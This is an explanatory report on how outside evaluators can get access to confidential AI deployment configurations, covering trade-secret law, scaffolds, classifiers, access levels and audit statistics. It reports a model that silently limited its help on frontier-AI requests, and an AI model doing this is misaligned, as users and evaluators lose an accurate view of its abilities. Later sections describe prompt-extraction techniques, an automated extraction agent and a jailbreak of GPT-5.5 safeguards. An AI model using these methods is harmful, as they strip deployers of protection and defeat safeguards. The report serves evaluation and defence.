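# Giving outside evaluators access to confidential AI deployment configurations

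## What a deployment configuration contains and why companies keep it secret

An AI product, such as a customer-service chatbot or a coding assistant, consists of a model and a deployment configuration. The model is the trained neural network, which takes in text and produces text. The deployment configuration is everything around the model that shapes how the product behaves: the company's standing instructions, the tools the model can use, the program that runs it, the documents that program looks up, the filters on what goes in and out, and settings. Two products that run on the same model can therefore behave quite differently.

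Evaluators are people or organizations outside a company that test its systems or check its claims about them. Companies often treat their configurations as confidential, and some have gone to court to defend them as trade secrets. An evaluator who tests the bare model may be testing something other than what the public uses, but a company that hands over its configuration may lose control of it. Methods ranging from contracts to cryptography can give evaluators access without giving the secret away. The best choice depends on what the configuration contains, who holds it, and why they want to keep it secret.

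The company that trains a model is its developer, and the company that builds a product on it is the deployer. Anthropic is both, because it trains the Claude models and sells the Claude apps. Most deployers only rent a model from another company. Nearly all the public evidence comes from a handful of leading developers, so it applies less well to ordinary deployers.

### The parts of a configuration

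The best-known part is the system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before the user's messages. It sets the model's role, its safety rules, the format of its answers and the limits on its use of tools. The model receives it together with the conversation so far, the user's message, any retrieved documents and any tool results, as *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes. *PromptCOS* (2025), a paper on detecting stolen prompts, concludes that encryption and access control can't fully protect a system prompt because the model has to read it on every request. A deployer that rents a hosted model is therefore already sending its prompt to another company each time.

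System prompts can be long, and most of their text concerns tools and procedures rather than values. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) collected 407 system prompts from 62 companies and sorted the text by function. Outsiders had extracted or reconstructed the great majority of the prompts. About 58% of the words dealt with tools and procedures and about 5% with safety policy, though these figures are rough because the sorting program classified 35 of 48 sample passages correctly. The study also compared five prompts that Anthropic publishes with leaked versions for the same models. The published texts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and most of the difference was material about tools. Four of the five leaked versions contain at least three quarters of the official text word for word, which is some evidence that they are genuine. If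 the leaks are genuine, even a company that publishes its system prompt may be publishing a small part of it.

Tool definitions list what the model can do besides write text. Each has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that fixes the form of the inputs. To use a tool, the model writes a request, and the scaffold, the program that runs the model as an agent, carries it out and returns the result. The scaffold also keeps memory, retries after failures and controls when the agent stops. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model by default calls a tool when a user's request fits the tool's described capability and it doesn't already have the answer, and the system prompt can change when it does so. Rewording a description can therefore change what the product does even if the tool's code stays the same.

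Retrieved data is the material the scaffold fetches for the model to read, such as web pages, customer records, and internal manuals. Sampling settings control how the product picks each next word from the model's scores. The main setting is temperature, a number that divides the scores before they become probabilities. At a low temperature, the product almost always picks the most likely word, and raising the temperature makes it pick other words more often.

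Safety classifiers are separate filters that read inputs or outputs and can block, alter or reroute them. Their settings reflect choices about which errors to accept. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, to catch some requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Routing determines which model answers. A blocked request to a Fable model may go to a less capable Claude model instead, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that professional testers could not easily tell which model was answering.

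A single product can contain the secrets of both the developer and the deployer. When a deployer gives Claude tools, Anthropic automatically adds a special system prompt. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company also runs classifiers on every request to the Fable models, checking everything the model reads, including files and search results. When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's own apps switch to another model by default. Deployers who use the API, the interface for other companies' programs, have to set up this switch themselves, and until they do, a blocked request returns a refusal. Anthropic's guide for these customers shows a refusal labelled with a broad category, such as "cyber". The deployer thus chooses how to handle a blocked request but not which requests the developer blocks. It could give an evaluator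 every file it owns and still be unable to show how the developer's classifier works.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, an insurer rents a hosted model and builds an assistant that lets customers report damage and ask about their claims. The assistant's system prompt has 8,000 characters, or roughly 1,300 words, which is close to the average of 1,368 that Patsakis and colleagues found for narrow assistants embedded in other products.

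| Part | In the invented assistant | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A general-purpose model on the developer's servers | Developer |
| Developer's additions | Hidden tool instructions and safety classifiers | Developer |
| System prompt | 8,000 characters: tone, coverage rules, signs of fraud, when to call in a human adjuster | Insurer |
| Tool definitions | Six tools: look up a policy, open a claim file, search past claims, estimate repair costs, draft a letter, hand over to an adjuster | Insurer; a supplier owns the price database behind the cost estimates |
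| Scaffold | A retry loop: up to three attempts if a tool fails or the output classifier rejects a draft, then a handover to an adjuster | Insurer |
| Retrieved data | Policies, claim files, past claims | Insurer |
| Output classifier | Blocks drafts that promise payment or reveal another customer's data | Insurer |
| Routing | The developer's classifiers block a request; the insurer's settings send it to a second model | Both |
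| Sampling settings | Low temperature, limit on answer length | Insurer |

### When a configuration is a trade secret

Trade secret law protects valuable information for as long as it stays secret. Unlike a patent holder, the owner doesn't have to register or publish anything. The main federal statute in the United States is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which relies on the definitions in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021). Almost any business or technical information can qualify if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

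The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), or Trade Secrets Directive, sets much the same test. The information must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and have been protected by reasonable steps. The definition suits AI products particularly well because information can count as secret "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", even if the components are common knowledge. Many sentences in the insurer's prompt would be banal on their own ("be polite to the customer"), but the full working set of coverage rules, fraud signs and tool instructions could still count as secret.

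A company can show a trade secret to an outside evaluator without losing legal protection for it. In US law, a person who learns a trade secret under a duty to keep it confidential, and then discloses or uses it without consent, commits misappropriation. The Directive likewise makes it unlawful to disclose a secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement. If the insurer shows its prompt to an evaluator who has signed such an agreement, the prompt can remain a trade secret. The agreement can also help the insurer show that it took reasonable measures to protect the prompt. US courts have treated confidentiality agreements and need-to-know restrictions as evidence of such measures, as lawyers at Weil, Gotshal & Manges write in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The commentary to the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction, notes that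 prosecutors need not prove that a secret never got out, only that its owner took reasonable measures to guard it.

The Directive also covers audits that the law requires. Acquiring or disclosing a trade secret during such an audit is lawful, and the recipient must still keep any duty of confidence the law imposes.

The duty of confidentiality has to last, though. The Weil lawyers cite *Analog Technologies v Analog Devices*, a 2024 appeal in which a trade secret claim failed because the agreement between the companies no longer limited what the defendant could do with the information. An insurer whose contract with an evaluator lapses after two years might lose a claim for the same reason.

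It is less clear whether a system prompt qualifies as a trade secret, since users can sometimes talk a product into revealing it. US law does not count reverse engineering as improper means. The Directive allows anyone to study and test a publicly available product, unless a valid legal duty forbids it. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, raised the question in three suits against competitors in 2025. It accused one of them, Pathway Medical, of using trick questions to extract its system prompt. It dropped that case after another defendant, Doximity, bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that the second case was settled. The case against Doximity was also settled, as Hughes (2026) reported that October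 in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*. None of the three suits reached a final judgment on the question.

The Weil lawyers think a court might find trick questions improper, especially where they break the product's terms of use, or might regard them as ordinary reverse engineering. Until this is settled, a cautious company has good reason to be strict. If it lets an evaluator read the prompt without a signed confidentiality agreement, a rival's lawyer will bring that up later.

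### Why companies want secrecy

Companies worry that rivals will copy their configurations. A system prompt is plain text, so a rival that gets hold of one can paste it into a competing product and skip the work of writing and testing it. *PromptCOS* aims to counter this threat. Rivals could also copy tool descriptions, the scaffold and the choice of data. OpenEvidence claimed secrecy for its prompt and for how it selects and weights medical sources and handles repeated queries, according to the law firm Steptoe. The defendants replied that it had failed to identify any trade secret in the prompt.

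Fear of copying is a poor reason to hide a temperature setting, which is worth little by itself. Distillation, the training of a rival model on another model's outputs, is a separate problem from copying a configuration. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* describes Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese companies did this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Hiding a system prompt does little to stop distillation, because it works from the outputs.

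Companies also keep configurations secret so that attackers can't use them to get around safeguards. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, warns that outside access can endanger both trade secrets and the controls a company uses to prevent misuse. The concern about misuse applies most to safety classifiers and routing rules, since someone who knows what a filter detects can rephrase a request until it passes. It also applies to some prompts, because a dishonest claimant who read the list of fraud signs in the invented assistant's prompt would learn what to leave out of a claim.

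It is debatable how much of a typical prompt deserves protection on security grounds. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) examined prompts that had leaked from deployers' applications and found access secrets, such as private keys, in 1.6% of them and proprietary defence rules in 0.8%. Keys shouldn't be in prompts anyway. Tool instructions are far more common and can help an attacker hijack an agent, so the security argument applies more widely than those percentages suggest, though not to instructions about tone of voice.

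Companies also keep configurations secret to avoid embarrassment, though they are less likely to admit this reason. The system card for Claude Fable 5, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model, disclosed that the model would limit its own usefulness on requests about frontier AI development without users seeing it. Willison quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fortune (2026) reported that a backlash from researchers and developers began within hours. Anthropic's help page now lists such requests among those that visibly switch to another model. Anthropic had disclosed the limit itself, if only in a paragraph of a 319-page document, so this was hardly a cover-up, but other companies will have noticed the backlash. Silent rerouting, hidden limits and instructions about what not to mention can embarrass a company, and they are the parts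 of a configuration that an evaluator has most reason to examine. The law only partly protects secrecy about them, because the Directive protects people who reveal wrongdoing in order to protect the public interest.

Contracts with suppliers can prevent a company from cooperating even when it wants to. The invented insurer licenses its repair-price database. If the licence requires confidentiality, the insurer would itself be misusing a trade secret if it gave the data to an evaluator without the supplier's consent. The same applies to any confidential documents it has from the model's developer. Customer records also raise privacy concerns, and the insurer and the evaluator cannot agree to waive the customers' privacy rights for them.

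### Terms for an evaluator's access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes kinds of access by what the evaluator gets to see. Black-box access lets the evaluator only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access gives full access to the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Outside-the-box access covers the documents, code, logs and staff that explain how a company built and runs a system.

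Most of a deployment configuration falls under outside-the-box access. An evaluator could have the complete weights of the insurer's model and know nothing about the 8,000 characters that steer it. With black-box access to the finished assistant, the evaluator sees answers shaped by the whole configuration but can't examine any part of it separately. Casper and colleagues give input and output filters as their example. When the claims assistant declines to answer, the model may have refused, the insurer's classifier may have rejected three drafts in a row, or the developer's classifier may have stopped the request before it reached the model. These cases can look the same from outside.

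## How much of the configuration an evaluator needs

Evaluators may need to examine the parts of a configuration separately, because researchers have found that these parts can have a very large effect on how a product behaves. The clearest numbers come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) made up of small, unfamiliar puzzle games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by acting.

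### The same model under different scaffolds

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 under one scaffold and 70.3% under another. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon had a wider gap, 97.5% against 49.8%. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tests the same model under both scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter uses memory features built by the model's developer, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

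Settings and scaffold also interact. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Under the standard scaffold, scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, and the level labelled "none" scored 35.2%, higher than low effort. Under the adapter, every level scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. Because the effect of reasoning effort depended so much on the scaffold, an evaluator can't safely test settings and scaffold separately and add up their effects.

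The choice of scaffold even affects which model ranks first. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard scaffold, with 81.2%. On ARC Prize's public results list, GPT-6.2 is first with 100% and Fable 5.2 has 97.72%, but the list doesn't show which scaffold produced either score. The same list has OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July, a score from the standard scaffold, and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, which matches the adapter score. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% under the standard scaffold was still a huge improvement, but a reader of the list would credit the model with progress that came partly from the software around it.

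OpenAI had objected to the standard scaffold that summer in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score to two features. The scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. One keeps the reasoning, and the other summarizes old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

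That is close to comparing a company's app with the bare model it rents out, though OpenAI copied its products' memory settings and didn't test ChatGPT itself. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in the higher score. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. That is true if the aim is to compare models, but an evaluator who wants to know how a product behaves has to use the settings that customers get. ARC Prize has since said it will report and label both kinds of score on its leaderboard.

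For dangerous capabilities, even the deployed configuration may be the wrong thing to test. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a scaffold in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and plans with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this scaffold and 38.3% with OpenAI's product settings. The higher score is somewhat inflated because the researchers reran games that scored below 80, using more reasoning effort, and kept the better result. Anyone who rents a model through an API can build such a scaffold, so an evaluator who wants to know what a criminal could do with the model needs to try strong scaffolds, including ones the developer doesn't sell. For the insurer's claims assistant, the deployed configuration is the right target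 because customers can't replace the scaffold.

These results are limited evidence about ordinary products. ARC-AGI-3 is a severe test of memory over long tasks, and changing the scaffold would probably matter less for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. The scores also measure skill, not how often a badly written prompt makes an assistant behave badly.

The best-known evidence about how configuration affects behaviour comes from two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt. In July Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot and said the problem was independent of the underlying model. Companies have reasons to prefer such explanations, since a prompt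 is easier to fix than a model. But if xAI was right, an evaluator could have thoroughly tested the model alone the day before either incident and had no warning.

### Filters that hide what the model can do

A safety classifier can make a capable model look incapable. In June 2026 Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how researchers evaluate AI, objected that undisclosed filters on Claude Fable 5 kept evaluators from telling whether the model had failed a task or a filter had blocked it. One of these filters was the hidden limit on requests about frontier AI development that had caused the backlash against the model.

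Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 research tasks and it completes 60. If the model was unable to do the other 40, its success rate is 60%. If a hidden filter caused 20 of the failures, the model completed 60 of the 80 tasks the filter didn't affect, or 75%. If the filter caused all 40, the test didn't show where the model's abilities end. More testing of the same kind doesn't help, because the evaluator can't tell what caused the new failures either.

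Now that Anthropic makes these switches visible and labels refusals in its API, an evaluator can count blocked requests and leave them out of the score. The label doesn't reveal the classifier's rules, so Anthropic gives up very little secrecy.

An evaluator of a finished product may still not see the label. When the insurer's settings send a blocked request to the second model, the evaluator sees only the ordinary answer that the customer sees, unless the insurer passes on a record of the switch.

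A flag is also not enough when the evaluator wants to know how much protection a filter adds, because that requires comparing results with the filter on and off. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe how evaluators can estimate what safeguards contribute by querying a version of the model that doesn't refuse or by switching off the classifiers. They also warn that what an evaluator learns about the classifiers this way would help attackers if it leaked.

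The release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 raised a different problem, whether the evaluator had tested the final safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. OpenAI released it to the public anyway and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests from ordinary users. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way to get past those safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. OpenAI also said that its own external testing campaigns confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But AISI could not properly run the tests needed to verify that final configuration.

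OpenAI may well have been right. Transformer acknowledges this and notes that the company also monitors users and bans suspicious accounts. But the public had only OpenAI's assurances about the safeguards it launched, because the independent finding was about an earlier version. A written description of the fix would not have helped much. AISI needed to attack the final version, with enough time to do it properly.

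### What testing from the outside can establish

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, mainly because its results are clearly attributable to the system. If the claims assistant tells a customer how to fake a burglary, that answer is direct evidence of how the assistant behaves, whatever its instructions were. A line in the system prompt that forbids such advice is weaker evidence of its behavior, because the model may ignore it.

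They also list practical advantages. The company doesn't have to reveal its algorithms or data. The same test works on differently built systems and keeps working when a company changes its methods. Testing is cheap enough to repeat often, and auditors can test a system before release or in situations that haven't arisen yet. These advantages suit deployers especially well. For example, an industry body could send the same 500 requests to 40 insurers' assistants without learning how any of them works.

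Casper and colleagues are much less satisfied with black-box testing. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter, and their choice biases the result. Failures that ordinary test sets miss, such as jailbreaks or planted triggers, are the hardest to find this way. A company that knows the test can also adjust its product to pass without fixing the fault. The insurer, for example, might add a line to its prompt for each question the evaluator asked last year. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input-output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

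Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues that black-box audits can't reveal a developer's intentions, can't determine whether it follows best practice, and don't always supply what a person needs for legal redress. They disagree about how often an evaluator should go further. Cen and Alur think full access to everything that went into a system is often unnecessary, because an audit that many companies have to undergo can't be tailored to each one. Casper and colleagues want deeper access wherever the stakes call for closer scrutiny. But much of their case rests on techniques that need a model's weights, and the insurer doesn't have the weights of its rented model. For a deployer, the useful part of their argument concerns code, documents and deployment details.

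Cen and Alur propose deciding how much access to add by treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, such as "this assistant treats both groups alike", and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. The threshold for rejection sets the rate of false alarms. Once the presumption and threshold are fixed, the auditor can calculate what evidence the test needs.

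Suppose the claims assistant hands 30% of one group's claims to a human adjuster. With common statistical conventions (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference), an evaluator needs roughly 350 test claims from each group to detect a rate of 40% in the other group, and about 3,800 from each to detect a rate of 33%. If the company allows only 1,000 queries, the evaluator can test for the larger difference but would probably miss the smaller one. Charnock and colleagues likewise note that limits on the rate of queries to advanced models can prevent evaluators from reaching statistically significant results.

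Some claims can't be established with any realistic number of queries. Suppose an evaluator tries 3,000 times to make the assistant pay out money without approval, and every attempt fails. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 3,000 straight failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about one attempt in a thousand succeeds. At 100,000 attempts a year, that still allows about 100 improper payments. This estimate also assumes that real attackers would try the same sorts of things as the evaluator, when they have every reason to try others. A company that claims improper payment is *impossible* needs another kind of evidence.

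The choice of presumption also affects the insurer's incentive to disclose. If everyone presumes that the assistant is fair until an evaluator proves otherwise, the insurer benefits from secrecy. But if a regulator presumes that payments are unsafe until the insurer proves otherwise, the insurer has a reason to show the evaluator its tool code.

### Levels of access and assurance

Evaluators and companies have lacked a shared vocabulary for negotiating access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't say concretely what that is. Charnock and colleagues try to fill this gap by treating access to the model, information about it, and time separately. They count deployment configurations as information, along with training data, internal test results and details of safeguards.

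They then combine the three into levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update or a low-risk model. AL2 adds limited access to the model's internals and substantial information, for a release with a significant jump in capability. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for the largest jumps or when the decision to release depends on the result.

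Treating model access and information separately is more useful to deployers than the levels, in which the two rise together. An evaluator of the claims assistant may need to read all of the insurer's tool definitions and routing rules while having only black-box access to the rented model. None of the levels matches this combination of comprehensive information and minimal model access. This is hardly a flaw in the scheme, since the paper is about dangerous capabilities at leading developers, but an evaluator who applied its levels to ordinary products could ask for weights the company doesn't hold or settle for too few documents.

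More documents don't help an evaluator much without time to design tests around them. According to Charnock and colleagues, AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest outside assessments exceed 20 working days. An evaluator who receives a 20,000-word prompt, six tools and a scaffold on Monday, with a report due on Friday, will probably fall back on the tests it already has.

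In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) ask how confident the reader of an audit is entitled to be. They define four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, the best of current practice, to AAL-4, at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they get more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. The authors think AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. Some of them work for organizations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits, though they are candid about how much the methods still need to improve.

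Their framework makes it harder for a company to give shallow access and then advertise a deep audit. If the insurer selects which parts of the prompt to show, the evaluator should state in the report that the conclusion depends on that selection. Casper and colleagues likewise want auditors to disclose their access and methods, because readers can't interpret a clean result without that information.

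Brundage and colleagues also warn against "abstraction errors", in which an evaluator tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. The ARC-AGI-3 results show how large such an error can be. Conclusions can also go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the software around their models. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. A finding about the claims assistant might assume that the tool definitions and routing rules haven't changed, and someone would have to check that against the live product.

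### When one kind of access can replace another

A company may grant some kinds of access but not others, so it matters whether one kind can replace another. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng studied court disputes over automated systems and concluded that different forms of access are often "functionally exchangeable". In that case, the party seeking evidence can accept a substitute that still serves its purpose, and the company can protect what it considers most sensitive.

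Evaluators could use several substitutes for direct access to a configuration. An evaluator who wants to know whether the developer's classifier caused a refusal needs only a flag on each request that shows whether it did. One who suspects that the list of fraud signs disadvantages some customers could have the insurer run the assistant with and without the list, through an interface that hides the text. Logs can sometimes replace a tool's code, because they record what the tool did on real claims.

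Other substitutes for direct access can fail, including published descriptions and validation studies. Two American courts had to decide whether defendants could examine the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence. In 2015 a California appeals court refused, reasoning that published descriptions of the method, expert testimony and validation studies were enough. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court allowed access. The defence in that case could point to FST, another DNA program based on the same method. An audit of FST's source code had found that the program left out some weakly informative places in the DNA. Nobody could have learned this from the method or the documentation, and the omission was later found to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. The New Jersey court also noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies.

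Reading a description of a system is thus a poor substitute for reading the system itself. A diagram of the insurer's claims process might show a human approving every payment, while the code makes an exception for small amounts. Reading about new safeguards also can't replace attacking them, as GPT-5.5 illustrates.

Cen and colleagues also point out that the person who wants access has to show why it is necessary, and often can't do so without already having it. The defence in New Jersey got around this problem by pointing to a fault in a similar program. Evaluators could do the same, using a fault in one insurer's assistant as a reason to inspect the same part of another's.

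Companies can also avoid scrutiny by describing part of a system as office software. In a Canadian immigration case, the government presented a program called Chinook as a tool that displayed applicants' information to officers. The court did not grant access to the spreadsheets, the officers' notes or a related risk score. Yet the way a program displays information can influence a decision, and Chinook also offered officers ready-made reasons for refusal. A deployer could similarly describe its scaffold's retry loop and routing rules as routine infrastructure. Evaluators shouldn't accept that description without examining those parts, given how much scaffolds changed the results on ARC-AGI-3.

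These cases involve lawsuits and mostly older kinds of software. A voluntary evaluation is different because the company can decline. The idea of swapping still applies, but companies may not like one condition, which is that the evaluator, not the company, should judge whether the substitute was good enough and be free to report that it wasn't.

### Access for four claims about the insurance assistant

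Decisions about access should start with the claim the company wants confirmed. The table below applies this approach to four claims the invented insurer might make. "Varying" the configuration means changing or removing a part and running it again.

| Claim | Run it | Read it | Vary it | See logs and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It refuses unlawful requests | Essential, with the complete product and many phrasings | Helpful for choosing what to try | Only to learn which part refuses | A flag for each filter that acts |
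| It treats groups alike | Essential, with thousands of matched claims if small differences matter | Helpful, because fraud signs can stand in for group membership | Essential for finding the cause of a difference | Essential for outcomes after human adjusters decide |
| No tool can pay out unapproved sums | Can disprove the claim but can't prove it | Essential: tool definitions, tool code and account permissions | Helpful: send forged inputs straight to the tools in a test copy | Helpful: payment records and the staff who run the payment system |
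| Its safeguards cover all traffic | Covers only the evaluator's own requests | Essential: routing rules and fallbacks | Essential: force each fallback and watch what happens | Essential: complete counts of requests and filter checks |

The evidence is stronger for some columns than for others. Experiments such as those on ARC-AGI-3 support running the complete configuration and varying its parts, although they used leading developers' models and measured skill at games. Individual cases such as FST support reading the configuration. The case for logs and interviews rests mostly on argument, including comparisons with audits in other industries. The table itself is based on reasoning about a hypothetical product, and a real evaluator would have to adjust it.

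An evaluator can do most of the testing for the claim about unlawful requests without seeing the configuration. The insurer's promise is about what customers can get from the assistant, and it doesn't matter to them whether the model or a filter refuses. Reading the prompt would help the evaluator find weak spots sooner, but the insurer could reasonably keep its fraud signs hidden and give the evaluator more queries and time instead.

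Checking for equal treatment requires more access. The evaluator can submit pairs of claims that differ only in the customer's name or neighbourhood and compare the answers. If the answers differ, the insurer will want to know why, and finding out requires rerunning the test without the fraud signs or with a different retrieval of past claims. These tests cover only the assistant, and a human adjuster decides the cases it hands over, so the evaluator also needs the final outcomes for real customers, with safeguards for their privacy.

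To verify that the assistant cannot make payments, the evaluator has to read the code behind its tools and check what its account may do in other systems. None of the six tools is defined as making payments, but a definition only describes a tool to the model. Suppose that opening a claim file with an estimate below €200 triggers an automatic payment in the insurer's older claims system. The tool's definition would read "open a claim file" and the prompt would contain nothing about payment, but the assistant could still send someone money. The insurer can withhold the instructions about tone, the fraud signs and most of the rest of the prompt without weakening the finding, because they don't affect whether the assistant can make payments. Before agreeing to that, the evaluator should see an outline of the whole configuration, since an insurer that chooses the relevant parts alone may accidentally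 leave out one that matters.

The claim that safeguards cover all traffic is the hardest to check from outside. An evaluator's own requests may all pass through the output classifier while those from a partner's website or an old version of the phone app bypass it. Answers from the second model, which takes over when the developer blocks a request, might bypass it too. The evaluator can trigger that fallback on purpose, but needs staff to list every route by which customers reach the assistant, and logs to find any routes the staff forget. The evaluator can also match every answer that customers received with a record that the classifier approved it. Comparing the total number of answers with the total number of checks isn't enough, because the retry loop can produce three checks for one answer and so hide answers that had none. The insurer can provide the approval records for its own classifier,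 but it receives only refusals from the developer's classifiers, so the evaluator has to ask the developer to confirm that those ran on every request.

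## How configurations leak without any evaluator

An insurer deciding what to show an evaluator should first ask how much of its configuration a rival could get anyway. A rival could often get most of the system prompt. Parts that the model never reads, such as the code behind the tools, are much better hidden.

### How prompt extraction works

In prompt extraction, a user recovers a hidden system prompt by querying the product. The model processes the company's instructions along with the user's message, so it can repeat or reformat those instructions like any other text. Telling the model to keep them confidential may not prevent this, because that line is also part of the text and a user's request can override it.

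*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* traced that competition inside three small open models. A language model scores each earlier word and converts the scores into weights, which determine how much each earlier word influences the next word. The conversion is exponential, so a word whose score is higher by 1 gets about 2.7 times the weight. When extraction succeeded, the attacker's words tended to score slightly higher than the company's protective instruction, and the conversion turned that small difference in score into a large difference in weight, starting with the first word of the answer.

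Attackers can ask for the prompt indirectly by spreading the request over several turns or presenting it as a formatting job. They can also reconstruct the prompt from the product's answers. *PromptKeeper* (2024), which proposes a defence, points out that ordinary questions about what an assistant can do also reveal parts of the prompt, because the prompt describes the assistant's role and limits. The insurer can hardly stop customers from asking such questions.

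*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that chooses among 28 techniques to extract configurations. The agent ranks each technique by its success rate so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln *N* / *n*), where *N* is the total number of attempts and *n* is the number made with that technique. It therefore favors techniques that have worked but keeps trying those it has used less. A rival using such an agent needs an account and time more than it needs skill.

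### How researchers score an extraction

When researchers know the true prompt, the strictest way to score an extracted copy is exact match, which counts a copy with one changed word as a failure. Most studies therefore also measure how much of the text overlaps, but this can score a copy with the opposite meaning above an accurate paraphrase. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells an agent to read the user's calendar and summarize upcoming meetings. On a common overlap measure, a version telling the agent to *refuse* to do these things scored 84 out of 100, while a faithful restatement in different words scored 27.

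Researchers can instead compare meanings. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures the angle between the two lists. A similarity of 1 means they point the same way. This measure is more sensible but can still overstate how much an attack recovered. On one phone-operating agent, an older attack reached a similarity of 0.74 without recovering any of the prompt's key terms, such as its tool names and restrictions. Two descriptions of a phone agent will resemble each other whatever the details, so Li and colleagues also measure the share of key terms recovered.

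Nobody outside the company knows the true prompt for most commercial products, so researchers repeat the extraction and look for agreement. They assume that a model inventing its instructions would invent different ones each time. *Just Ask* compares results from repeated uses of one technique and from different techniques, then counts an average score of 0.7 or more as success.

Agreement between a model's answers doesn't prove them true, however, because a model can evidently give the same false answer about itself many times. Eleven of the 41 models in *Just Ask* named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one.

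### Measured success rates

In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito recovered between 42% and 74% of prompts word for word, depending on which of seven open models they tested. Those models are obsolete, but later studies of deployed products have found leaks at least as common.

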